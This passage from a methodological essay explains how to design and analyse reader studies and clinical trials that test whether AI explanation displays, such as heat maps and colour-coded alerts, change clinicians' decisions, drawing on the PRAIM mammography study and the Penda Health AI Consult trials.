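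The other risk is the order of the conditions. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, six radiologists diagnosed from brain MRI reports first unaided, then with AI six weeks later. The researchers shuffled the cases within each session, but the AI session always came second, so any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the AI.

A better crossover uses two sets of films. Half of the radiologists read set 1 with heat maps and set 2 without, and the other half do the reverse, with the order of the displays also balanced. Every film then appears with both displays, and no radiologist sees the same film twice. Radiologists may still carry habits from one display to the next, so a separate group for each display is preferable for the primary comparison if the researchers can recruit enough people. In that design, they would randomize junior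 and senior staff separately.

### Recruiting the real users

The participants should be the people who will use the display, in roughly the mix of experience found at the hospital. In the dermatology experiment, explanations affected lay people and physicians differently, so students or online workers cannot replace radiologists. Online participants may also be inattentive. In the first experiment by Matzen and colleagues, 21 of 57 people answered at random.

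Researchers also need to report how many people leave each arm. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, 156 participants consented and 101 were included in the analysis. Of the other 55, 42 had not finished. If long explanations drive away impatient radiologists, the radiologists who remain in the long-explanation arm will be more careful on average than those in the other arms, and the explanations will seem to have caused the difference.

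### Preregistration

Before the first radiologist takes part, the researchers should publicly register the hypothesis, primary outcome, number of participants, exclusion rules, planned analysis and how they will mark the answers. Spitzer and colleagues, who preregistered their study, had radiologists type in their diagnoses and counted an answer as wrong if it named a blocked stomach outlet but not the syndrome that caused it. The findings were similar when they counted partly correct answers as right. The people marking the answers should not know which arm each answer came from.

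Preregistration does nothing about a flawed design, so a registered study with different advice in each arm is still hard to interpret.

### Why 152 decisions are not 152 independent facts

A radiologist who stands by her own answer on one film will probably do so on the next, so two decisions by the same person give less information than one decision from each of two people. Decisions about the same film are also related, because if one piece of wrong advice is especially tempting, it will mislead radiologists in every arm. A test that treats all readings as independent therefore gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

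A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating how much clinicians and films vary. For radiologist $i$ and film $j$, where the radiologist was first right and the AI wrong, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{keeps the right answer}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_i + u_i + v_j + w_j E_i .$$

$E_i$ is 1 if the radiologist sees heat maps and 0 if she doesn't. $u_i$ represents how firmly she holds to her own answers, and $v_j$ how easy it is to resist the wrong advice on this film. The last term, $w_j$, lets the heat map do more harm on some films than on others. $\beta_1$ is the answer to the primary question. A fall in RSR from 80% to 65% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.46.

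Researchers often leave out $w_j$, which can make them greatly overestimate power. Suppose the heat map's effect on RSR varies between films with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An experiment planned for 80% power would have only about 48% if every radiologist saw the same three seeded errors, even if the calculation fully allowed for differences between radiologists. If each radiologist instead saw three errors drawn at random from a pool of 30, power would be about 76%. Xu and colleagues similarly drew each lay participant's photographs from a pool of 82.

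Radiology has its own methods for the same problem, called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. The most common version, by Obuchowski and Rockette, calculates an accuracy measure such as AUROC for each reader with each display and models it as

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the effect of display $i$, $R_j$ is the skill of reader $j$, and $(\tau R)_{ij}$ is how differently that reader responds to the display. The errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are correlated because everyone reads the same films. Free software exists for these methods, and they also work for sensitivity and specificity. They suit RSR less well, since each radiologist's RSR covers a different handful of films, so a mixed-effects model is the better choice for the primary outcome here.

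The analysis also determines which radiologists and patients the result applies to. In Hillis and Schartz's MRI example, five readers needed 213 cases for the conclusion to apply to other radiologists and other patients. They needed 166 for it to apply to other radiologists reading the same cases, and 126 for it to apply to the same readers with other patients. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not have been enough to generalize to both other radiologists and other patients. Spitzer and colleagues' main analysis averaged each radiologist's score over the 20 cases, which allows for differences between radiologists but strictly supports conclusions only about those cases. They report that a mixed-effects model gave consistent results.

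Researchers should also analyse all participants in the arm to which they were assigned, whether or not they looked at the explanation, because excluding those who didn't would undo the random assignment. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, radiologists often consulted the heat map but rarely used the numerical explanations.

### Showing that an explanation does no harm

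In a small study, even a large fall in RSR may not be statistically significant. To claim safety, researchers have to name in advance the largest fall they would tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin, and show that the confidence interval excludes any larger fall.

Smaller margins require larger samples. If RSR is really 80% with and without the heat map, ruling out a fall of 10 percentage points takes about 252 informative decisions per arm (80% power, one-sided 2.5%), and ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 1,005. Researchers who expect the heat map to raise RSR need fewer, because the difference to be detected is then the margin plus the expected benefit, but that expectation is a risky assumption for a feature whose safety is in doubt.

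Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the same idea. They treated odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20 as practically no effect, and required 95% of the probability to fall in that range. In their first experiment, they compared judges who had the explanation and supporting data with judges who had neither, and only 34.8% of the probability fell in the range. They therefore could not conclude that there was no improvement, although they had not detected one.

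### The sample size

The number of informative decisions per arm needed to detect a difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 65%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.238 and 0.523. The square of their sum is 3.10, and dividing by $0.15^2$ gives 138.

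The figure of 138 informative decisions per arm assumes that decisions are independent. Suppose 10% of decisions are informative and each radiologist reads 20 films, so that each provides $m = 2$ informative decisions. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.1$, the number of informative decisions needed per arm rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho = 1.1$, from 138 to 152. At two per radiologist, each arm needs 76 radiologists and all four arms need 304, whereas the median imaging study had 10 clinicians.

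Some radiologists will drop out. If the researchers lost participants at the same rate as Spitzer and colleagues, they would have to enrol about 118 per arm to finish with 76.

Seeding more errors lowers the number. The table assumes that radiologists are initially right on two-thirds of the films that the AI gets wrong.

| Seeded errors in 20 films | Informative decisions per radiologist | Decisions needed per arm | Radiologists per arm |
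|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (15%) | 2 | 152 | 76 |
| 6 (30%) | 4 | 180 | 45 |
| 9 (45%) | 6 | 207 | 35 |
| 12 (60%) | 8 | 235 | 30 |

The first three additional errors reduce the number of radiologists needed per arm by 31, but the last three reduce it by only five. With 12 errors, the AI is also so inaccurate that no hospital would buy it and any attentive radiologist will stop relying on it. If that happens, RSR will rise in both arms and the difference between them may shrink. Suppose RSR is 90% without the heat map and 85% with it. Detecting that difference takes 686 independent decisions, which means 146 radiologists per arm with 12 seeded errors. That is nearly twice as many as the set with three errors requires.

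Longer sessions are a better way to recruit fewer radiologists because the error rate can stay at 15%. With 40 films and six errors per session, 45 radiologists per arm are enough, although total readings per arm rise from 1,520 to 1,800. A crossover in which each radiologist reads 20 films with the heat map and 20 without would need about 63 radiologists in total for the primary comparison, instead of 152, assuming no carry-over and the same correlation between a radiologist's decisions across displays. All of these figures also assume the large pool of seeded errors described above.

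### Checklist for a published study

The first three failures below usually invalidate a claim about an explanation's safety. The others weaken the claim to a degree the reader has to judge.

| Question | Sign of failure | What it does to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one arm get the same AI without the explanation? | The only comparison is with unaided clinicians | Credits the explanation with the effect of the advice |
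| Do all arms with AI get identical advice? | The AI's accuracy differs between arms; each format has its own prompt or model | Confuses better advice with a better display |
| Do the researchers report wrong advice separately? | A single figure for accuracy; no count of AI errors | Hides harmful reversals |
| Is there an uninformative explanation of equal length? | The explanation arm simply has more to look at | Leaves content and mere presence mixed together |
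| Do the seeded errors cover enough different cases? | Everyone sees the same two or three | Describes those cases more than the display |
| Could clinicians' answers have changed? | Unaided accuracy near 0% or 100% | Makes "no effect" or "resilience" almost inevitable |
| Is the AI's error rate plausible? | Half the advice is wrong; warnings or practice cases full of errors | Makes clinicians more vigilant than at work |
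| Does the order of conditions vary? | The session with explanations always comes last | Counts practice as a benefit |
| Are the participants the intended users? | Students, online workers or language models | May not carry over to clinicians |
| Do similar numbers finish in each arm? | High dropout, or no figures by arm | Compares different kinds of people |
| Did the researchers register one primary outcome? | No registration, or a different outcome in the paper | Lets chance findings through |
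| Does the analysis allow for clinicians and cases? | A simple test on thousands of readings by a few people | Makes the result look too certain |
| Does a claim of safety rest on a stated margin? | "No significant difference", with a wide interval or none | Mistakes a small study for a safe display |

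## Testing explanation features in clinical use

A reader study can meet every item on the checklist and still poorly predict what happens in a hospital, because its participants aren't treating patients. Researchers therefore have to test the display in the clinic, and they can limit the risk by doing so in stages. They first run the AI with its output hidden, then let a few supervised clinicians use it, then run a larger randomised trial of the display, and keep measuring after everyone has it.

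### What a reader study leaves out

Clinicians have less time at work than in a study. In the German breast-screening programme, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The step-by-step explanations that Spitzer and colleagues tested take longer than that to read. A busy radiologist may stop halfway, and a partly read explanation may have a different effect from one read in full.

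Disease is also rarer in clinical use than in studies. The German programme found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 160 examinations, so radiologists spend most of the day confirming that nothing is wrong. Study sessions also end before habits form. After six months of using the tool, a radiologist may look at the heat map before the film, or may no longer notice the heat map.

Finally, a wrong answer in a reader study harms nobody. *Do as AI say*, an experiment that gave physicians eight cases through a website, acknowledges that such a tool captures the risk of a decision poorly. The effect of real responsibility is hard to predict. A radiologist who is responsible for a patient may check the AI more carefully, or she may follow it more often because a mistake would look worse if she had overruled it.

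### Silent running

In silent running, the AI analyses real patients' images as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. Researchers later compare the stored output with the confirmed diagnoses. Silent running shows how often the AI is wrong on this hospital's patients and how often its output differs from the signed report. Researchers need both figures to work out how large the later trial has to be. The software should store the heat maps too, so that the team can count how many load late or highlight something outside the lungs. Silent running can't show how an explanation affects clinicians, because they don't see it.

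*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The researchers had already tested the system on 115,973 older mammograms from five British screening services, but the live data differed enough that the AI's threshold needed recalibration. A team that skipped the silent run would have tested its explanation displays with the wrong mix of AI errors.

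A silent run has to be long because disease is rare. If 2% of films show a pneumothorax, 1,000 films contain about 20. An AI that finds 16 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could be from 56% to 94%. With 10,000 films, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

The team also needs a rule for cases when the hidden AI finds a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. A second radiologist could check these films soon after the first signs her report. This would protect patients but slightly change the care that the researchers are trying to observe.

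### A supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few clinicians use the display with real patients while somebody checks their decisions. Even a small pilot can reveal faults that a reader study would miss.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, found many such faults in AI Consult, software in which a language model checks a clinician's notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its development. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, and several of its staff are co-authors. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

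The January 2025 version runs automatically whenever the clinician moves out of an important field in the patient's record. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, and yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Testing led to many changes in the software's design. Without the green checkmark, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. When the software checked the notes only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, in a loop. After the launch, observers at the clinics found that the software had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, and engineers had to cut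 the average response time to under three seconds.

Finding no unsafe advice in a pilot is weak evidence of safety. Penda's quality team audited 100 visits with the first version and found none, but zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. Those outputs came from a newer version and all carried red alerts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

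### Randomising the display

As in the reader study, researchers need to compare the same AI giving the same advice with and without the explanation. They then have to choose what to randomise.

| Unit | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or films | The display has little effect once it leaves the screen | Every clinician sees both displays |
| Clinicians | The display may change habits | Colleagues talk and share patients |
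| Shifts | A team looks at one screen together | Staff work on both kinds of shift |
| Clinics | The display changes how a whole department works | Needs many clinics and far more patients |

Randomising films is the most efficient choice, for the same reason that a crossover is efficient. Its weakness is contamination, where one display affects decisions made with the other. A radiologist who has learned from heat maps that the AI reacts to chest tubes will remember this on films without a heat map. Suppose heat maps lower RSR by 15 percentage points, and a third of that effect carries over to films without them. The measured difference is then 10 points, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many decisions to detect it. Contamination is especially dangerous in a trial meant to show that a feature is safe, because it can make a harmful feature look harmless.

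Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians for this reason, but some contamination remained. Clinicians from both arms treated 306 of the patients, mostly because of routine events such as shift changes, and a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult. Earlier use of the tool was probably a larger source of contamination. About half of Penda's clinicians had used it for 11 weeks in a previous study, which ended on 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began enrolling patients. Some control clinicians had therefore probably used AI Consult until just before the trial, and may have kept what they had learned from it.

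Randomising larger units reduces contamination but requires more patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and assumed that clustering would multiply the required sample size by 1.5. By the formula used earlier for reader studies, $1+(m-1)\rho$, this implies a $\rho$ of about 0.006. If patients of the same clinic were as alike as patients of the same clinician, randomising the 16 clinics, with nearly 600 patients each, would have raised the factor to about 4.3.

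With so few units, chance can also leave the arms unbalanced. In the trial, one clinic contributed 24 control patients and 329 AI patients, while another contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients. Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The imbalance between clinics is the most likely reason for the reversal. A trial of displays should randomise clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda's earlier study did.

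In a stepped-wedge rollout, every hospital starts without the feature, and chance decides when each one gets it.

| Hospitals | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On |

Most of the "on" months come late, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the feature. The analysis therefore estimates a separate level for each month. For hospital $k$ in month $t$,

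$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{right decision}) = \beta_0 + \gamma_t + \beta_1 E_{kt} + u_k ,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the effect of the month, $u_k$ is the hospital's usual level, and $E_{kt}$ is 1 if the explanation is on. This design suits a hospital group that has already decided to introduce a feature everywhere. It is a poor choice for an explanation whose safety is in doubt, because the plan ends with every patient exposed to it. A parallel trial, in which half of the clinicians never see the feature, leaves the decision open.

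Live trials also need more decisions than reader studies because researchers cannot ethically insert wrong advice into real patients' care. In the earlier hospital example, the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 decisions. Collecting 138 such decisions takes 6,900 films per arm, before allowing for clustering. Ruling out a 5-point fall in RSR takes about 50,000. Harm to patients is rarer still. For AI Consult, simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials of a display will therefore usually have to measure decisions and use patient outcomes to check for serious harm.

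### What the software has to record

For every case, the software should log:

- the clinician's answer before the advice, if she gave one
- the AI's output, the version of the model and its alert threshold
- the display that the trial assigned and what actually appeared, including delays and failures
- whether she opened the explanation and how long it stayed on screen
- her final decision, the time, and any reason she gave for overriding the AI
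- the confirmed diagnosis and how the hospital confirmed it

An open explanation isn't necessarily one that she read, so the fourth item gives only an upper limit on use.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*) used a thorough but expensive method to check decisions about patients who go home. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which had come after the feedback. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design provides a first answer, a final answer and an independent standard for judging both in live care. Comparing drafts with revisions measures the effect of the feedback as a whole, so a study of explanations would also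 have to randomise whether the feedback included reasons.

### A prompt that appears on disagreement

The German study, PRAIM, shows how much can be learned about a single feature from a log. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and either could use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If the radiologist called one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider.

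| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Women screened with AI support | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Prompt shown because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Prompt accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts they saw. The figure would have been 27% if calculated from a log of only the AI's scores and the acceptances. Of the women recalled after an accepted prompt, 38% had cancer, and the other 337 had further tests but no confirmed cancer. Among all women recalled in the AI group, 14.5% had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected prompts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

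The researchers say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the prompt. This may overstate the prompt's effect, because for 59% of the women in the AI group, the other radiologist worked without the AI viewer and might have flagged the cancer anyway. But 204 cancers is 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is consistent with the estimated difference in detection between the AI group and the control group (1.0 per 1,000, interval 0.3 to 1.7).

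The researchers did not randomise the AI or the prompt. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and some used AI to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusts for the radiologists and the AI's tag. In a trial, the software should assign the display, because a feature will look better than it is if clinicians can avoid it on difficult cases.

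The "normal" tag deserves as much attention as the prompt, because it could make radiologists search less carefully. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this tag (13 per 100,000), and those in the control group found 25 among 107,164 (23 per 100,000). The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with a less careful search. However, the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags (12 per 1,000 against 11), which suggests no loss of care, and with so few cancers the difference in detection could be due to chance.

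The prompt combines an alert with a mark on the image, so the results don't show whether the mark helps. The software could have shown the mark in a random half of the 2,233 prompts and only the alert in the rest. If we ignore clustering, this comparison could have detected a difference of about 6 percentage points in acceptance, or a rise in confirmed cancers from 9% of prompts to nearly 13%.

### Colour-coded alerts in Kenya

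In the first study of AI Consult, Penda randomised clinicians within each clinic to use the whole tool or none of it. In the control group, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare the groups on the study's main usage measure, the share of visits "left in red", in which at least one final response from the model was red.

At first, the share was similar in the two groups, at 35% to 40%, because clinicians were missing or ignoring the alerts. Penda then made the software more reliable, sent colleagues to coach clinicians, and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. Based on physicians' review of the notes, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 6.4% in the first month and 16.0% afterwards. The interface, the alerts and the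 reasons are unlikely to explain that change, since clinicians had them from the start. But the coaching and the faster software came at about the same time, and the intervals for the two periods overlap, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

"Left in red" measures agreement with the AI, regardless of whether the AI was right. Physicians found a significant error in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the colour was unrelated to errors. Some of the mismatch between colour and errors is noise, because pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. But a clinic that rewards low red rates will also reward clinicians for giving in to wrong alerts. Nobody tested whether the green checkmark made clinicians less likely to notice their own mistakes.

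The outcome measure favours AI Consult, because the tool tells clinicians when their notes lack important information, and physicians then graded those notes. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but part of that fall may reflect better note-writing rather than better history-taking.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Experts again rated the notes as better with AI, but treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so a modest benefit remains possible.

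The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. The main problem in these cases was therefore under-reliance, even though each alert came with a reason. The experts chose only red alerts for this review, so it could not detect over-reliance on a mistaken green.

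This trial also randomised access to the whole tool. Neither AI Consult study compared alerts with and without the model's reasons, and Penda changed from feedback on request to automatic alerts without a randomised comparison. PRAIM and the two Kenyan studies together cover half a million patient visits, but none of them measured the effect of explanations. The expensive parts of a trial were already in place in Kenya, so hiding the reasons from a random half of the AI group would have required little more than a software change and a larger sample.

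### How the effect changes with familiarity

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* concludes from interviews with 14 intensive care clinicians that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and that clinicians later judge it by how well it has served them. Eleven of the 14 linked their trust to repeated use and consistent performance. But none of the 14 had used AI decision support (11 had used only non-AI decision support, and three had used no computerised support), so they were predicting their own behaviour from a prototype on a screen. Mingels (2026), who reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, similarly found that clinicians get to know a system by experimenting with it at work.

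If these clinicians are right, a month-long trial will overstate both the benefit and the harm of an explanation. Researchers should run longer trials and report the effect separately for early and late use.

More worryingly, experience may not teach clinicians when the AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

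| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with drug / without | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Gave drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave drug to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

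Physicians kept believing the labels, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Because physicians followed the labels, the average physician in the first experiment left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. In the second experiment, however, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover.

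Vinas and colleagues suggest that deferring to a system that seems official may be sensible when the disease is unknown and there is no other information. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments included no explanation, so they can't show whether one would have helped. Still, these physicians got immediate feedback on every patient, while a radiologist who rejects a correct prompt may not learn of the mistake for years, so a hospital can't count on its staff to notice that an AI has become unreliable.

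### Monitoring and reporting

After the rollout, the hospital has to do that counting itself, using the system-level outcomes defined earlier. A department that reads 10,000 films a year has about 50 decisions a quarter in which only the radiologist is right. That is enough to estimate RSR to within about 11 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 65% would probably show up within two quarters, but a fall of 5 points could go unnoticed for more than a year. Hospitals that use the same product should therefore pool their data.

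A simple comparison over time can't separate the effect of the display from the effects of other changes. During PRAIM alone, the manufacturer updated the device ten times and its AI models three times. To maintain a current comparison group, a hospital could hide the explanation from a small random group of clinicians and rotate the group every few months. An update that alters the explanations should go through a short silent run first.

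Two reporting guidelines list what researchers should publish about these stages. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care. Its list includes how the system presented its output to users, how much they used the system, how often they agreed with it, and when and why they departed from its advice or changed their minds because of it. It also includes usability results, errors, and any learning curves the researchers measured. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Its list includes the version of the algorithm, the expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the AI's errors.

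Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, and their report names the model and describes how clinicians responded to red alerts. But both guidelines govern reporting, so a trial can comply fully even if no group receives the same advice without an explanation. The effect of the explanation then remains unknown.

### Whether it is right to withhold explanations

A randomised trial deliberately withholds the explanation from some clinicians. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review, raises one objection to withholding it. Two physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's mistakes, and the AI's explanation is the nearest substitute for that conversation. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that patients have a claim to an explanation too, because informed consent still requires physicians to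 give the reasons for a recommendation, however opaque the AI.

These arguments are strong if the explanation is faithful and helps clinicians judge the advice. A trial is necessary because nobody knows whether it does help. The review itself notes the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. Without the heat map, a physician can still tell her patient what the X-ray shows, that software flagged a possible pneumothorax, and how often the software is right.

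Withholding an explanation can also harm patients. Physicians in *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study that followed an experiment, distanced themselves from a system when they could no longer follow its rationale, and often went back to their own assessment. Patients would then lose the benefit of correct advice. In the earlier hospital example, the AI alone is right in 60 of every 1,000 decisions, so if hiding the explanation lowered RAIR from 75% to 70%, three more patients per 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis. This risk is a reason to measure RAIR during the trial and to stop the trial if RAIR falls too far. Showing a harmful explanation to every clinician would also hurt patients, and without a comparison group nobody would notice the harm.

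Withholding an explanation is also easier to justify than withholding an alert. In Penda's first study, the software detected possible mistakes in the control group but showed no alerts during the visit. In a trial of explanation displays, every clinician gets the same advice, and only the accompanying explanation differs.

Patients in the later Kenyan trial gave written consent before the consultation, while the ethics committee for PRAIM waived individual consent. A waiver seems reasonable for a display trial if the AI is already part of normal care and an independent board reviews harmful reversals at set points. Clinicians should know that they are taking part, because the trial studies their decisions and its logs could embarrass them. They could also have access to the explanation after signing the report, in case a patient or colleague asks for it. Some would apply what they learned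 from it to later films, so the researchers would have to accept a little contamination.
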